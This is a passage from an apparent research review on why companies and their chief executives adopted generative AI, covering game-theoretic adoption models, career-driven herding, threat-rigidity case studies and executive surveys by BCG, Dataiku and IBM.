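Reinganum's conclusion is most likely to hold when the new technology is so good that the old one can't compete. Gilbert replies that when the old technology is still a close substitute, one can easily construct plausible examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as the newcomer.

The bidding model also assumes that the two companies can't make a deal afterwards, which Salant (1982) disputed in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If the newcomer wins the patent and can sell it, the incumbent will pay up to 9 for a patent worth 6 to the newcomer. So a company that expects to be able to buy the successful start-up has less reason to hurry.

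A bigger difficulty in applying this argument to generative AI is that it depends on an exclusive patent. A bank that signs a contract for a language model can't stop start-ups from signing the same contract. It can pre-empt rivals only in things that are scarce, such as customers or skilled staff. If the newcomer will arrive anyway, and adopting would raise the incumbent's profit from 3 to 5, then adopting is worth 2, the same as without a threat.

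### Racing to be first

Firms can race to adopt a technology even when anyone can buy it. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) traces the idea to a 1981 model by Reinganum. In the model, two firms can adopt a cost-cutting technology whose price falls over time. Adoption by one firm hurts the other, and the first adopter gains more from it than the second. Reinganum assumed that each firm commits in advance to an adoption date. One firm then adopts early, the other adopts later, and the early one does better.

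*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms that can change their planned adoption dates. Suppose the best time to go first is year five, when leading is worth 20 and following is worth 14. Neither firm will wait until then, because its rival would adopt just before it. The threat of pre-emption pushes adoption earlier, perhaps to year three, when the technology is so expensive that leading is worth only 14, the same as following.

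This is probably the best model of what Amodei and Tan describe, which is large companies signing contracts earlier than they used to. Both firms adopt sooner than they would like, and the one that moves first ends up no better off than the one that follows. But Fudenberg and Tirole also show that if the gain from moving first is too small, both firms may wait and adopt together at a late date that suits them both. According to *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, very unpredictable demand can also make joint adoption the only outcome. Established companies that mostly compete with one another could therefore be content to delay together.

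The evidence in Hoppe's survey is mixed. When one of two daily newspapers in an American town closed in the 1960s, the survivor became less likely to buy the new offset printing presses, as you would expect if competition had been speeding up adoption. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered.

### When a rival's adoption makes waiting worse

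A firm may gain more from adopting a technology, or lose more by waiting, because its rivals adopt it. Economists call this strategic complementarity. For example, a company that takes two days to answer customers starts to lose them once a competitor answers in seconds. In Reinganum's 1981 model, a firm instead has less to gain from the technology once its rival has it, but strategic complementarity often seems more plausible.

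Two hypothetical insurers, Alder and Birch, each earn 10 if neither uses AI to settle claims. Adopting it costs 3. If only one adopts, it wins customers and earns 14, or 11 after the cost, while the other falls to 4. If both adopt, neither wins customers from the other and competition passes the savings on to policyholders, so each earns 9, or 6 after the cost.

| | Birch waits | Birch adopts |
| --- | --- | --- |
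| Alder waits | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 4, Birch 11 |
| Alder adopts | Alder 11, Birch 4 | Alder 6, Birch 6 |

If Birch waits, Alder earns 11 by adopting and 10 by waiting. If Birch adopts, Alder earns 6 by adopting and 4 by waiting. Alder does better by adopting in either case, and so does Birch. Both adopt and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if they could have agreed to wait.

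Adopting AI was the right decision for Alder even though its profit fell from 10 to 6, because it would have fallen to 4 if Alder hadn't adopted. The small returns that most companies in McKinsey's survey reported are therefore consistent with a rational decision to adopt, but also with wasted money. Avoiding a larger loss justifies adoption only if customers really do leave companies that wait, and the adopters' own accounts can't show whether they do.

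At a cost of 3, Alder gains by adopting whatever Birch does. At a higher cost, its best choice can depend on what it expects Birch to do. Before costs, adopting adds 4 to Alder's profit if Birch waits (14 instead of 10) and 5 if Birch adopts (9 instead of 4). If adoption costs 4.5, Alder loses 0.5 by adopting when Birch waits and gains 0.5 when Birch adopts, so it should adopt only if it thinks Birch is more than 50% likely to adopt. Two outcomes are stable. Either both companies wait and earn 10 each, or both adopt and earn 4.5 each.

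In this range, a supplier can sell to both insurers by using a rumour to persuade each that the other is about to sign, and both will be worse off. Below a cost of 4, they would buy without the rumour, and above 5 they wouldn't buy even with it. The claim that fear drove adoption therefore depends on the size of the cost. Chat subscriptions are cheap, and a company may buy them whatever its rivals do. Rebuilding a claims department is expensive, so beliefs about competitors should have the most influence there.

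Economists summarise such a game with a reaction function, which gives a firm's best response to each choice its rivals might make. With complementarity the function slopes upwards, so more adoption by rivals leads to more adoption by the firm. In Reinganum's case it slopes downwards, so more adoption by rivals leads to less adoption by the firm. For example, suppose Alder and Birch earn 10 each without the technology, a lone adopter earns 16 while its rival earns 7, and both earn 11 if both adopt. Adopting adds 6 to the first adopter's earnings and 4 to the second's. If adoption costs 5, one firm adopts and the other waits until the cost falls below 4.

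Upward-sloping reaction functions don't always speed up adoption. Hoppe cites a 1985 model by Farrell and Saloner in which a technology becomes more useful as more firms use it. Each firm in the model has a reason to wait until keener firms have adopted. The benefit from others' adoption can therefore hold all firms back at first, though it produces a rush once adoption is under way.

### When the manager's job is at stake

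Alder and Birch model the company as a single decision-maker. But a chief executive decides for the company, and she may benefit from a choice that hurts shareholders.

In a simple example, an AI project succeeds with probability 0.3. Success gains the firm 10 and failure loses it 5, so the expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, and the shareholders would be better off without the project. Rivals have already started similar projects, and all the projects will succeed or fail together because they rely on the same technology. If the chief executive does not adopt and the rivals succeed, the board will dismiss her with probability 0.2. If she adopts and fails alongside them, the probability is only 0.05. In the other cases, the board will not dismiss her.

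Adopting carries a 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5% risk of dismissal. Abstaining carries a 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% risk. She adopts.

With these numbers, she prefers to adopt whenever the project's chance of success is above 20%, but shareholders benefit only if it is above 33%. She therefore adopts projects with chances between 20% and 33% at the shareholders' expense. The board could correct this by being harsher when she fails alongside others. Dismissing her with probability 0.1 in that case would raise her threshold to the shareholders' 33%.

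The same chief executive may also be too cautious. Suppose no rival has started, nobody would blame her for abstaining, and the board would dismiss her with probability 0.25 if she failed alone. She would turn down a project worth 4 to the firm, with a 60% chance of success, because it carries a 10% risk of dismissal and abstaining carries none. This fits the two opposite fears executives voiced in Seitz's discussion. Career stakes push managers to do what their peers are doing, which in 2023, when many large companies were banning ChatGPT, meant holding back.

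*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models herding among managers who are judged less harshly for a mistake that others also made. As *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) explains the model, some managers are able and others are not, and neither the managers nor their employers know who is which. Able managers see the same real evidence about an investment, which can be misleading, while the others see only noise. When two managers make the same mistake, the employer thinks it quite likely that both are able and were misled by the evidence, whereas a manager who departs from the other and is wrong looks like someone who saw only noise. The manager who decides later therefore copies the earlier one, even if her own evidence points the other way.

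Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required able managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, show that it doesn't, except under one particular assumption about the initial odds. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of success, and it gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 15 if it fails. On average it loses 1.25. A first manager sees encouraging evidence and invests. The next sees equally reliable discouraging evidence, which cancels out the first manager's and returns the chance of success to 55%. The labour market rates her on whether she predicted the result correctly, and success is still more likely than failure, so she invests even though she expects the project to lose money. This makes career-driven herding more plausible, because it can happen without an unusual link between what different managers know.

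### Copying because others may know something

A company can also copy its rivals without anyone worrying about their job. Bikhchandani and Sharma illustrate this with investors who decide in turn. Each has a private hint about whether an investment is good and sees what earlier investors did, but not their hints. If Angela and Bob both invest, Claire should invest even if her own hint is bad, because Angela's good hint cancels hers and Bob's choice is further evidence in favor. David then learns nothing from Claire's choice, because she would have invested whatever her hint, and he copies the others too. Economists call this an information cascade.

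Cascades start quickly and can easily be wrong. However accurate the hints are, there is more than a 93% chance that a cascade has started after four people have decided. If each hint is right 55% of the time, the crowd makes the wrong choice 43.4% of the time, hardly better than the 45% error rate of someone who decides alone. When a hundred companies adopt AI, their choices may therefore reflect the judgement of only the first two or three.

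But cascades also break easily. The participants know that a cascade rests on little information, so a modest piece of public news can end it. Career-driven herding should be harder to end, because the manager benefits when her ability remains uncertain.

### The case for waiting

The main argument against these reasons to hurry is that a firm can often do better by waiting to see whether the technology works. Suppose a project costs 8, which the firm can't recover, and is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing. Investing now is worth 0.5 × 20 − 8 = 2. If the firm waits a year, it learns what the project is worth and invests only if the value is 20. At an interest rate of 10%, waiting is worth 0.5 × (20 − 8) ÷ 1.1, or about 5.5. The firm should therefore wait, even though investing now would be profitable on average. Economists call the difference between the two values the option value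 of waiting.

Only strong competition can reverse this. Going ahead now is right only if the year's delay would cut the value of a successful project from 20 to below 12.4, with rivals taking nearly 40% of it.

In Jensen's 1982 model, which Hoppe describes, a firm waits to adopt a technology until its confidence that the technology is profitable first reaches a certain threshold. It starts with some confidence and revises it with every report it receives. Suppose 70% of reports are favourable if the technology is profitable and 30% if it is not. A firm that starts out 40% confident will be 78% confident after three favourable reports and one unfavourable one.

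Some results in this literature give reason to doubt that established companies will adopt quickly. Jensen later found that firms that are better at gathering information, as large companies with big technical departments are, set a stricter threshold for adoption and tend to adopt later. A study of American circuit-board makers by Weiss supports this. Balcer and Lippman showed that news of a coming improvement can make firms put off buying the current version. AI developers announce a better model every few months, so a company could reasonably wait indefinitely.

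Having rivals can also be a reason to wait. If one company's experience shows the others whether a technology works, each would prefer that another go first. In Hoppe's own model, two firms race to adopt if the technology is likely enough to succeed, but below a critical probability each waits for the other. A small drop in confidence can therefore make them stop racing, which can leave both better off because racing had reduced their profits.

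Generative AI weakens the case for waiting in one respect, because a company can try it cheaply and cancel. Suppose the firm in the example can spend 1 on a pilot that shows within weeks whether the project works, and pay the other 7 only if it does. The pilot is worth 0.5 × (20 − 7) − 1 = 5.5, as much as waiting a year and far more than going ahead in full. Sensible companies that felt no threat would then adopt early but limit their use until they knew more. This looks a lot like the pattern in the four-country survey, in which most firms used AI but the executives themselves used it little.

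### Telling the mechanisms apart

Counting adopters won't show which of these mechanisms led firms to adopt. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that firms making the same choice may only be responding to the same news, which they call spurious herding. The improvement in coding agents at the end of 2025 was an example, and it would have led companies to adopt without looking at their competitors. Even after allowing for such news, Bikhchandani and Sharma think the cause of herding is very hard to identify without data on what people expected. But the models predict different responses by firms to particular events.

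| Mechanism | A rival has adopted | Rivals' projects turn out badly | The manager owns the firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race to be first | Less reason to hurry, since the prize for leading has gone | Others slow down | No difference |
| Strategic complementarity | Firm speeds up | No change while customers still prefer adopters | No difference |
| Information cascade | Firm speeds up | Adoption stops quickly | No difference |
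| Career stakes | Firm speeds up | Managers keep going, then quit together | Adopts only if it pays |
| Waiting for information | Firm waits for that rival's results | Firm stays out | No difference |

*Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models why managers abandon projects at the same time. Managers who care about their reputation keep failing projects alive because stopping would reflect badly on their ability. When a public shock forces some projects to close regardless of their managers' ability, many other managers close theirs too, because doing so then damages their reputation less. If career stakes drove the adoption of generative AI, a market scare should lead many companies that it hardly affected to cancel their AI projects.

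Comparing owner-managers with hired executives is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of career stakes. But owner-run firms are usually smaller, and smaller firms adopt less AI for other reasons, so researchers would need to compare firms of similar size in the same industry.

The effect of a threat to a firm's survival is harder to identify, because the threat can work through a race or through complementarity, and these predict opposite responses to a rival that has already adopted. The best evidence would come from experiments that change only what firms believe about their competitors and measure how their own adoption responds. Even if firms clearly adopted more when they believed rivals had adopted, they may be doing so for fear of losing customers or because they think the rivals know something. Researchers could tell these motives apart by asking whether the firm became more optimistic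 about the technology or only more worried about its market share.

All of these models also assume that a threatened company can carry out what its managers decide, but research suggests that a threat can make organisations more rigid.

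## What earlier technologies show about threatened leaders

Psychology and management research make opposite predictions about how the leaders of a threatened company will act. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, suggests that they will take risks. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000. An executive who expects the old business to shrink anyway should likewise be willing to bet on a new technology.

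The threat-rigidity hypothesis, which management researchers proposed in 1981, suggests that threatened leaders consult fewer people, take decisions away from subordinates and fall back on familiar methods. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* tested both ideas together by separating the aspects of a threat that matter to each. Threats had the effects the literature predicted, but opportunities did not.

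### Eight newspapers and the internet

In his 2005 article *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, the Harvard management researcher Clark Gilbert compared case histories of eight newspaper organisations facing the arrival of digital media. He argued that a threat can make the same company both bolder and more rigid.

Inertia here means a company's failure to adapt, and Gilbert distinguished two forms of it. Resource rigidity is failure to move money and people towards a new technology, as when a newspaper refuses to pay for a website. Routine rigidity is failure to change how people work, even after the money has moved, as when the newspaper hires fifty people for its website and has them paste in the morning's printed stories.

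Managers at the newspapers knew about online publishing for some time before they spent much on it. They committed the money once they saw the internet as a threat to the printed paper. According to *Change in the presence of residual fit* (Gilbert, 2006), companies typically don't respond to an opportunity until their managers see it as a threat.

But the fear also affected how the newspapers spent the money. Senior managers kept decisions to themselves, staff experimented less, and the newspapers relied on the people and material they already had. Many of the resulting websites were close copies of the printed paper.

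The same fear could plausibly lead a company to fund a new project and also limit what the project tries. A danger to a profitable business is a persuasive reason to take money from it. But the danger also makes protecting the old business the purpose of the new project. Staff whose job is to defend a newspaper's classified advertising are unlikely to suggest giving adverts away free, even if a rival website is about to do so.

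Gilbert proposed putting the new business in a separate unit. In a 2006 article, he studied one newspaper organisation over time and at several levels of management. He found that senior managers could treat digital publishing as a threat and keep funding it, while people in the separate unit treated it as an opportunity and experimented. This made more work for the senior managers, who had to manage the inconsistencies between the units.

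This is evidence from one organisation that the arrangement can work. The 2005 study is broader, but eight companies in one industry are a small basis for a general theory. Newspapers were also an extreme case, because the internet threatened their readership and advertising at the same time.

### Booksellers and phone companies

In *Opportunity/threat perception and inertia in response to discontinuous change*, König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021) tried to replicate Gilbert's findings with case studies from German book retailing, which faced online sellers, and the European mobile phone industry. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry for Gilbert's article, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*.

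*Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of the replication from the business school ESCP, explains how the two studies differ. Gilbert held that companies would free the money if they perceived a threat, and only then. König and colleagues found that neither part of this claim was quite right.

Researchers concluded that "threat" mixes two separate judgments, one about whether the change will bring a loss or a gain and the other about how much control the manager has over it. Managers who expected a loss freed up money only when they felt they had a medium amount of control, probably because those who feel helpless see no point in spending and those who feel fully in control see no hurry. Managers who expected a gain could also free up money, provided they felt in control.

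The finding about gains weakens the argument that fear explains fast adoption of generative AI. A bank's managers might spend quickly because they expect to profit and think they can handle the technology. Generative AI probably gives managers an unusual sense of control, because they can start with a few licences and cancel them later. So a large AI budget is not by itself a sign of fear, even if Gilbert was right about newspapers.

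The idea of separate units held up better. ESCP reports that a separate venture developed its own identity and a sense of freedom, which led its people to see gains, feel in control and experiment. The disagreements with Gilbert that ESCP describes are mostly about money and don't overturn his finding that threatened companies cling to their routines. However, a handful of cases in two more industries isn't enough to establish that finding.

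ESCP also advises managers to talk deliberately about loss or gain to get people to commit resources. A chief executive who tells staff to adopt AI or die may therefore be using a management technique, so the statement is weak evidence of what the chief executive fears.

### What chief executives paid attention to

Other researchers studied larger samples instead of case histories. They counted how often top managers mentioned a new technology in documents such as the annual letter to shareholders, then checked what each company did next.

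Kaplan, Murray and Henderson (2003), in *Discontinuities and senior management*, used 23 years of data on 15 major drug companies to test whether senior managers' recognition of biotechnology's importance predicted how their companies responded to it, after allowing for other explanations. They concluded that recognition "may be an important predictor of action". Their caution is sensible because the sample is small and the years within each company are not independent of one another.

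*Framing the future*, Kaplan's 2004 doctoral thesis on fibre optics, followed 72 makers of communications technology from 1982 to 2001. Companies whose top managers treated optical technology as important went on to take out more optical patents, and the association was strong and statistically significant. *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives* (Kaplan, 2008) studied 71 such companies and found that the chief executive's thinking, the company's abilities and its incentives each had a separate influence on investment in optics.

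In *Cognition and Renewal*, Eggers and Kaplan (2009) studied when established companies entered the fibre-optics market. They used a hazard rate model, which estimates the chance that a company that hasn't yet entered will do so in the next period. Companies entered faster when their chief executives paid attention to the new technology and the industry it affected, and more slowly when the executives paid attention to existing technologies. Attention to the new technology may also have strengthened the effect of a company's existing focus on the industry.

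In *Managing the Future*, Yadav, Prabhu and Chandy similarly argued that chief executives of American retail banks have a direct and lasting effect on how their companies detect, develop and deploy new technology.

These studies support the claim that leaders matter. They are much weaker evidence about fear, because a word count doesn't show whether a chief executive mentions fibre optics as a source of growth or out of dread. The direction of cause is also uncertain. An annual letter describes the company's plans, so a chief executive may write about a technology because the engineers are already working on it. Executives worried about their jobs also have a reason to mention whatever is fashionable, both in these letters and in surveys.

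Companies that entered quickly did not always do well. Kaplan's data stop in 2001, as the fibre-optics market was collapsing. According to ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance*, the component maker JDSU shrank from about 29,000 employees to about 5,000, and Corning reportedly laid off 16,000 people and temporarily stopped making fibre. Some of the companies whose leaders had paid the most attention to the technology were probably among those that lost the most.

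### Seventy electric utilities

A later study, *Looking out of the window & into the mirror* (Eklund, Raj and Eggers, 2022), measured what happens between a leader's attention and a company's action at 70 listed American electric utilities from 2003 to 2019. These companies made money by generating power in large, distant plants and delivering it to customers. Rooftop solar panels threatened that business by letting households generate some of their own electricity, although only 1.3% of American residential customers had them by 2018.

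Eklund and colleagues counted relevant words in the prepared remarks from 2,692 quarterly calls with investors. They measured adoption as the share of a utility's residential customers with net meters, which credit a household for the surplus power it sends back to the grid. They compared each company with itself over time and accounted for state incentives.

On average, attention to the new business had little effect on adoption. The effect was in the expected direction, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about 17% of the time. However, the effect differed greatly between companies. The table shows the change in adoption, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in attention to the new business.

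| Characteristic of the utility | Effect in utilities with the least of it | Effect in utilities with the most of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers' attention to the old business | +0.37 | −0.07 |
| Number of subsidiaries | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Managers' attention to changing the organisation | +0.07 | +0.26 |

"Least" and "most" here mean the lowest and highest tenths of the sample. When managers also talked a lot about the old power stations, their attention to solar made no meaningful difference. The effect of attention in a utility with many subsidiaries was a sixth of the effect in a simple one. Talking about internal change helped, which fits Gilbert's view that freeing the money is only part of what is needed.

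The results for the old business were less clear. Attention to solar didn't reliably lead utilities to cut back their plans for large power stations. There was some weak evidence that utilities with more subsidiaries cut back more when their leaders paid attention to solar, contrary to what Eklund and colleagues expected. One explanation they offer is that inertia can also hold back further investment in the old business.

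Solar panels are bought by households rather than utilities, so this measure of adoption partly reflects customers' choices. Eklund and colleagues limit their causal claims for reasons like this. The study is still a useful check on the fibre-optics results because it suggests that leaders' attention has a large effect in some companies and almost none in others.

### Companies that saw the change coming

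In the best-known stories of failed incumbents, managers knew about the new technology. Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower studied makers of computer disk drives in the 1990s and found that leading companies often had working versions of the smaller drives that later displaced them. Their main customers didn't want smaller drives, so managers funded the projects those customers wanted instead. In Gilbert's terms this was resource rigidity, and a stronger sense of threat might have helped.

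Polaroid's problem was different. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti (2000) found that the company had invested heavily in digital imaging, which took up 42% of its research spending by 1989. But Polaroid had always made its profit on film and sold cameras to create demand for it. As Eklund and colleagues recount, its managers kept looking for the same kind of profit in digital cameras, which use no film. More fear would probably not have saved Polaroid, because it was already investing in the new technology but still relying on its old way of making a profit.

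Kodak made the mistake of pursuing digital photography partly to sell more film, for example through kiosks in shops. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, was experimenting with streaming before Netflix, but Netflix came to dominate streaming. A company's sales force can also be an obstacle to adopting a new technology. When electronic computers arrived, IBM changed its salespeople's incentives to suit them, while NCR had separate teams for mechanical and electronic machines that competed with each other for sales.

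These cases show that companies can recognize a threat and still fail, but not how often that happens. Writers chose most of them because the companies had failed, and few people write about a company that felt threatened and adapted. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* argues that threatened incumbents are more rational, active and innovative than their reputation suggests. On this view, a company that keeps improving its old product may be making good use of the years the product has left. Whether that is rigidity or good sense depends on how quickly customers leave, which managers don't know at the time.

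### What these studies predict for generative AI

If Gilbert is right, leaders who saw generative AI as a threat should have funded it quickly but changed little about how their companies worked. Senior managers would control which tools staff could use and for what. Most projects would speed up existing tasks slightly, and few would lead the company to reconsider whether it needed those tasks. A claims department, for example, would get a chatbot that summarises files but still pass each file through the same five desks.

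Shallow change alone wouldn't prove Gilbert's theory, because a company that felt no threat and ran a cheap trial would also change little. A threatened company should spend much more for the same small change. Suppose staff at two insurers of the same size use AI for 5% of their working hours, but one insurer has spent $1 million on trial licences and the other has spent $50 million on a company-wide programme. The cheap trial is ordinary caution, while the $50 million programme is what Gilbert's theory predicts, though an overpriced or badly chosen product would produce the same result.

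The utility results also suggest that large groups with many subsidiaries, such as international banks, should find it hardest to turn a chief executive's enthusiasm into action. Orders from the top are most visible in these companies.

Companies that banned ChatGPT in 2023 said they were worried about leaks, which is reason enough for the bans. Gilbert's theory could also explain them, since frightened managers might tighten control.

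### Why generative AI may be different

The comparison depends on whether generative AI threatens what a company sells. The internet took readers and advertisers away from newspapers, but a language model that drafts letters for an insurer doesn't take away its policyholders. Fitting the model into existing routines may be the best way for the insurer to use it, in which case the shallow change isn't rigidity.

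Christensen and Bower's argument would predict fast adoption of generative AI even if executives felt no fear. They found that established companies were good at adopting new technology when it gave existing customers what they already wanted. Quicker answers and cheaper service are improvements of this kind. If generative AI mostly helps established companies do their present work better, their fast adoption fits the older theory.

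Biotechnology may therefore be a better comparison than newspapers. It changed how drug companies discovered some of their products, but they still had to run clinical trials, satisfy regulators and sell to doctors, which they already knew how to do. Whether senior managers recognized biotechnology's importance seems to have mattered too, but a slow drug company could still buy or license a small biotechnology company's discoveries, while a slow newspaper had no comparable option.

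Cost is another difference. The newspapers Gilbert studied had to take people and money from a profitable business to build a new one, and they did so only when threatened. A company that just buys chatbot subscriptions may never face much resource rigidity.

Gilbert's remedy is also hard to apply to generative AI. A newspaper could put its website in another building with its own staff because the website was a separate product. An insurer, however, finds generative AI useful mainly inside claims handling, customer service and programming. A separate AI unit can experiment freely, but the claims department, where routine rigidity is strongest, eventually has to change how it works.

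Four years is also a short time for judging routines. The drug study covered 23 years and the fibre-optics data about 20, while ChatGPT has been available since late 2022. A company that has changed little so far may be rigid, or it may be where most companies are in their fourth year with any new technology.

The newspaper comparison fits best in industries where a chatbot gives customers roughly what the company sells, such as translation, stock photography and homework help. A photo agency that used image generators mainly to bring people back to its old catalogue would repeat Kodak's mistake. If Gilbert's theory applies to generative AI, it predicts that these companies spent early but changed too little, and that insurers of a similar size felt less pressure to do either.

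## What chief executives say is at stake, and whether the stakes were real

The economic models and the newspaper cases both depend on what a company's leaders believe will happen if they wait. In several large surveys, chief executives were asked about this directly, and their answers are the main evidence that fear for their companies or their jobs drove them to adopt generative AI. Most of the firms that paid for these surveys sell AI or advice about it, and one of them has published results that support both sides.

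### Surveys that report high stakes

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, surveyed 2,360 executives for *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), the latest edition of its yearly AI Radar. Half of the 640 chief executives among them said their "job stability depends on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026", and 72% called themselves the main decision maker on AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

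BCG also asked all the executives what they would do if their AI investments didn't produce the financial results they wanted within 12 months. Only 6% planned to pull back. Another 24% would add resources or bring in outside experts, and 70% would stay the course or make strategic changes. BCG's headline is that 94% will keep investing even if AI doesn't pay off in 2026. That would fit the career-stakes explanation, because managers who worry about their reputation keep weak projects alive. But the answer chosen by 70% combined staying the course with changing strategy, so some of those executives may have meant that they would run fewer and better projects.

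Dataiku, which sells software for building and controlling AI systems, paid Harris Poll to survey 900 chief executives in eight countries in February 2026. Their companies all had more than $500 million in revenue. According to Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), 80% thought their job would be at risk by the end of the year if AI failed, and 87% would stake their job on its success. While 83% planned to put AI agents into full production in 2026, only 31% were confident about deploying them at scale. Executives who go ahead despite such doubts are plausibly under pressure.

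A year earlier, in Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025), 74% of 504 chief executives said they could lose their job within two years if they failed to deliver measurable gains from AI. The two surveys differ too much to show that the rise from 74% to 80% reflects growing fear. In 2025 Harris Poll asked chief executives in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and in 2026 it added the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The time limit also shrank from two years to about ten months.

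A better comparison uses only the American chief executives. In 2026, 72% of them said their boards were pressing for measurable results from AI, up from 61% in 2025. Only 201 Americans answered the 2025 survey, but an 11-point rise is probably too large to be due to chance.

Dataiku's results also include some evidence against the idea that fear of falling behind drives spending. By early 2026, 65% of the chief executives were more worried about investing too much while the market had no clear leader, and 35% were more worried about investing too little.

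The best-known figure on the fear of falling behind comes from IBM (2025), which surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries with the research firm Oxford Economics. It found that 64% had invested in "some technologies" before they clearly understood the value because of the risk of falling behind. The statement isn't limited to AI, so a chief executive could have agreed with it because of a single earlier investment in blockchain. Only 37% thought it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology, and 65% said their company chose AI projects by their return on investment.

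IBM's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025), the report on the same survey, reports that 61% of the chief executives said competitive advantage depends on who has the most advanced generative AI. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to hurry. This figure bears more directly on survival, although a company can lose its advantage without going out of business.

IBM repeated the survey between February and April 2026, but IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) has no new figure for the fear of falling behind. In 2024 nearly half of the chief executives surveyed expected their investment in advanced AI to serve mainly growth by 2026, but in 2026 only 10% said it did. IBM concluded that they had been too optimistic about the pace of adoption. The comparison is imperfect because "advanced AI" meant generative AI in 2024 and AI agents in 2026. Even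 so, these chief executives, whose organisations had a median revenue of $5.8 billion, seem to have moved more slowly than they had planned.

### Why BCG's surveys disagree

In January 2026, the month it published AI Radar, BCG surveyed about 500 chief executives of companies with revenue of at least $100 million for *The CEO Insomnia Index* (2026). They rated how much stress they expected from each of eleven parts of the job over the next six months, from 0 (none) to 100 (extreme).

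| Expected source of stress | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Meeting growth targets | 73.8 |
| Managing costs | 64.0 |
| Meeting the board's expectations | 62.1 |
| Satisfaction of the workforce | 60.5 |
| Geopolitical and trade risks | 50.7 |
| Capability of the top team | 49.1 |
| Building a lasting legacy | 48.6 |
| Maintaining their reputation | 42.3 |
| Getting bottom-line value from AI | 40.9 |
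| Their own ability to lead | 39.7 |
| Pressure from activist shareholders | 35.5 |

AI ranked ninth of eleven. Of the chief executives, 28% felt high or very high urgency from boards, investors and others to get bottom-line value from AI within six months. The share was higher, but still a minority, at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue (42%), which the fear explanation is mostly about.

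Michelman (2026), in BCG's *AI Isn’t Keeping CEOs Up at Night*, suggests two reasons for the contradiction. One is that chief executives enjoy AI because it gives them something to build, and more than 80% of them found innovation energising rather than stressful. The other is that, although chief executives believe AI will eventually decide their future, boards haven't yet built it into the scorecards and reviews they use to judge them.

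Both are plausible, but the two questions would get different answers even if chief executives' feelings about AI were clear. AI Radar asked whether the job depends on AI, and the Insomnia Index asked how much stress AI will cause. Suppose a chief executive sees a 5% chance that her AI strategy will fail this year and is sure the board would dismiss her if it did. She also sees a 30% chance of missing her growth target, and a 50% chance of dismissal if she does. She can truthfully say that her job depends on getting AI right. But her risk of losing it is 5% from AI and 15% from growth, so growth causes her more stress.

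The eleven items also overlap. A chief executive who needs AI to cut costs may rate "managing costs" as very stressful and AI as only a little stressful. One whose directors ask about AI at every meeting may count that stress under the board's expectations. AI's ninth-place ranking therefore probably understates its importance, while the yes-or-no question in AI Radar overstates it.

In AI Radar, BCG also asked the same 640 chief executives which of several statements best described their feelings about investing in AI, and 62% chose "confident AI will pay off". The share who chose "pressured to act or risk falling behind" was 26% in Britain, 23% in the United States, 20% in Japan, 19% in continental Europe, 15% in the Middle East and Africa, 8% in Greater China and 3% in India. Far fewer than half chose pressure in any region, although half of the whole group had tied their job stability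 to AI.

Comparing countries gives slight evidence that pressure contributed to adoption. In the four-country survey described earlier, firms in the United States and Britain used AI more than firms in Germany. The American and British chief executives BCG surveyed also reported more pressure and less confidence than those in continental Europe. Adoption therefore matches pressure better than confidence across these three places. But three places are far too few to settle the question, and Germany is only one of the four countries in BCG's European group.

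The chief executives who spend heavily on AI don't seem to be the anxious ones. BCG sorted the 640 chief executives into three groups by their investment, staff training, time spent learning about AI, confidence and state of mind. About 15% were "followers", who felt anxious or conflicted and invested cautiously. The "trailblazers", also roughly 15%, spent the most and felt excited or prepared. According to BCG, the trailblazers were also under more pressure to deliver, so heavy spending may accompany pressure from other people, even if it doesn't accompany private anxiety. But a chief executive who has spent heavily on AI will face more questions about results, and the survey can't show whether the pressure led to the spending or resulted from it.

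### Pressure from the board

In another BCG survey, *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (May 2026), 61% of the 351 chief executives agreed that their board was rushing AI transformation. The chief executives thought 35% of a chief executive's performance review depended on meeting targets for the return on AI, while the 274 board members surveyed put it at 27%.

If boards push and chief executives give in, companies will adopt AI faster than their chief executives think wise, which is close to what the career-stakes explanation predicts. But these chief executives were complaining about the pace, so they may also have been slowing it down. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* points out that the survey can't show whether the boards or the chief executives were right, and that BCG didn't break down the results by industry. About three-quarters of the respondents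 came from private companies, where a few owners may control the board.

The gap between 35% and 27% may mean that chief executives overestimate how much boards care about AI, or only that the two groups came from different companies, since most of these people weren't on the same boards.

BCG also suggests that a lack of AI knowledge makes boards more impatient, because members who were less sure of their knowledge more often thought their company was moving too slowly. But the chart it uses to show this singles out members who were "uncertain" of their knowledge. They made up 2% of the 274, or about five people, which is too few to draw conclusions about boards in general.

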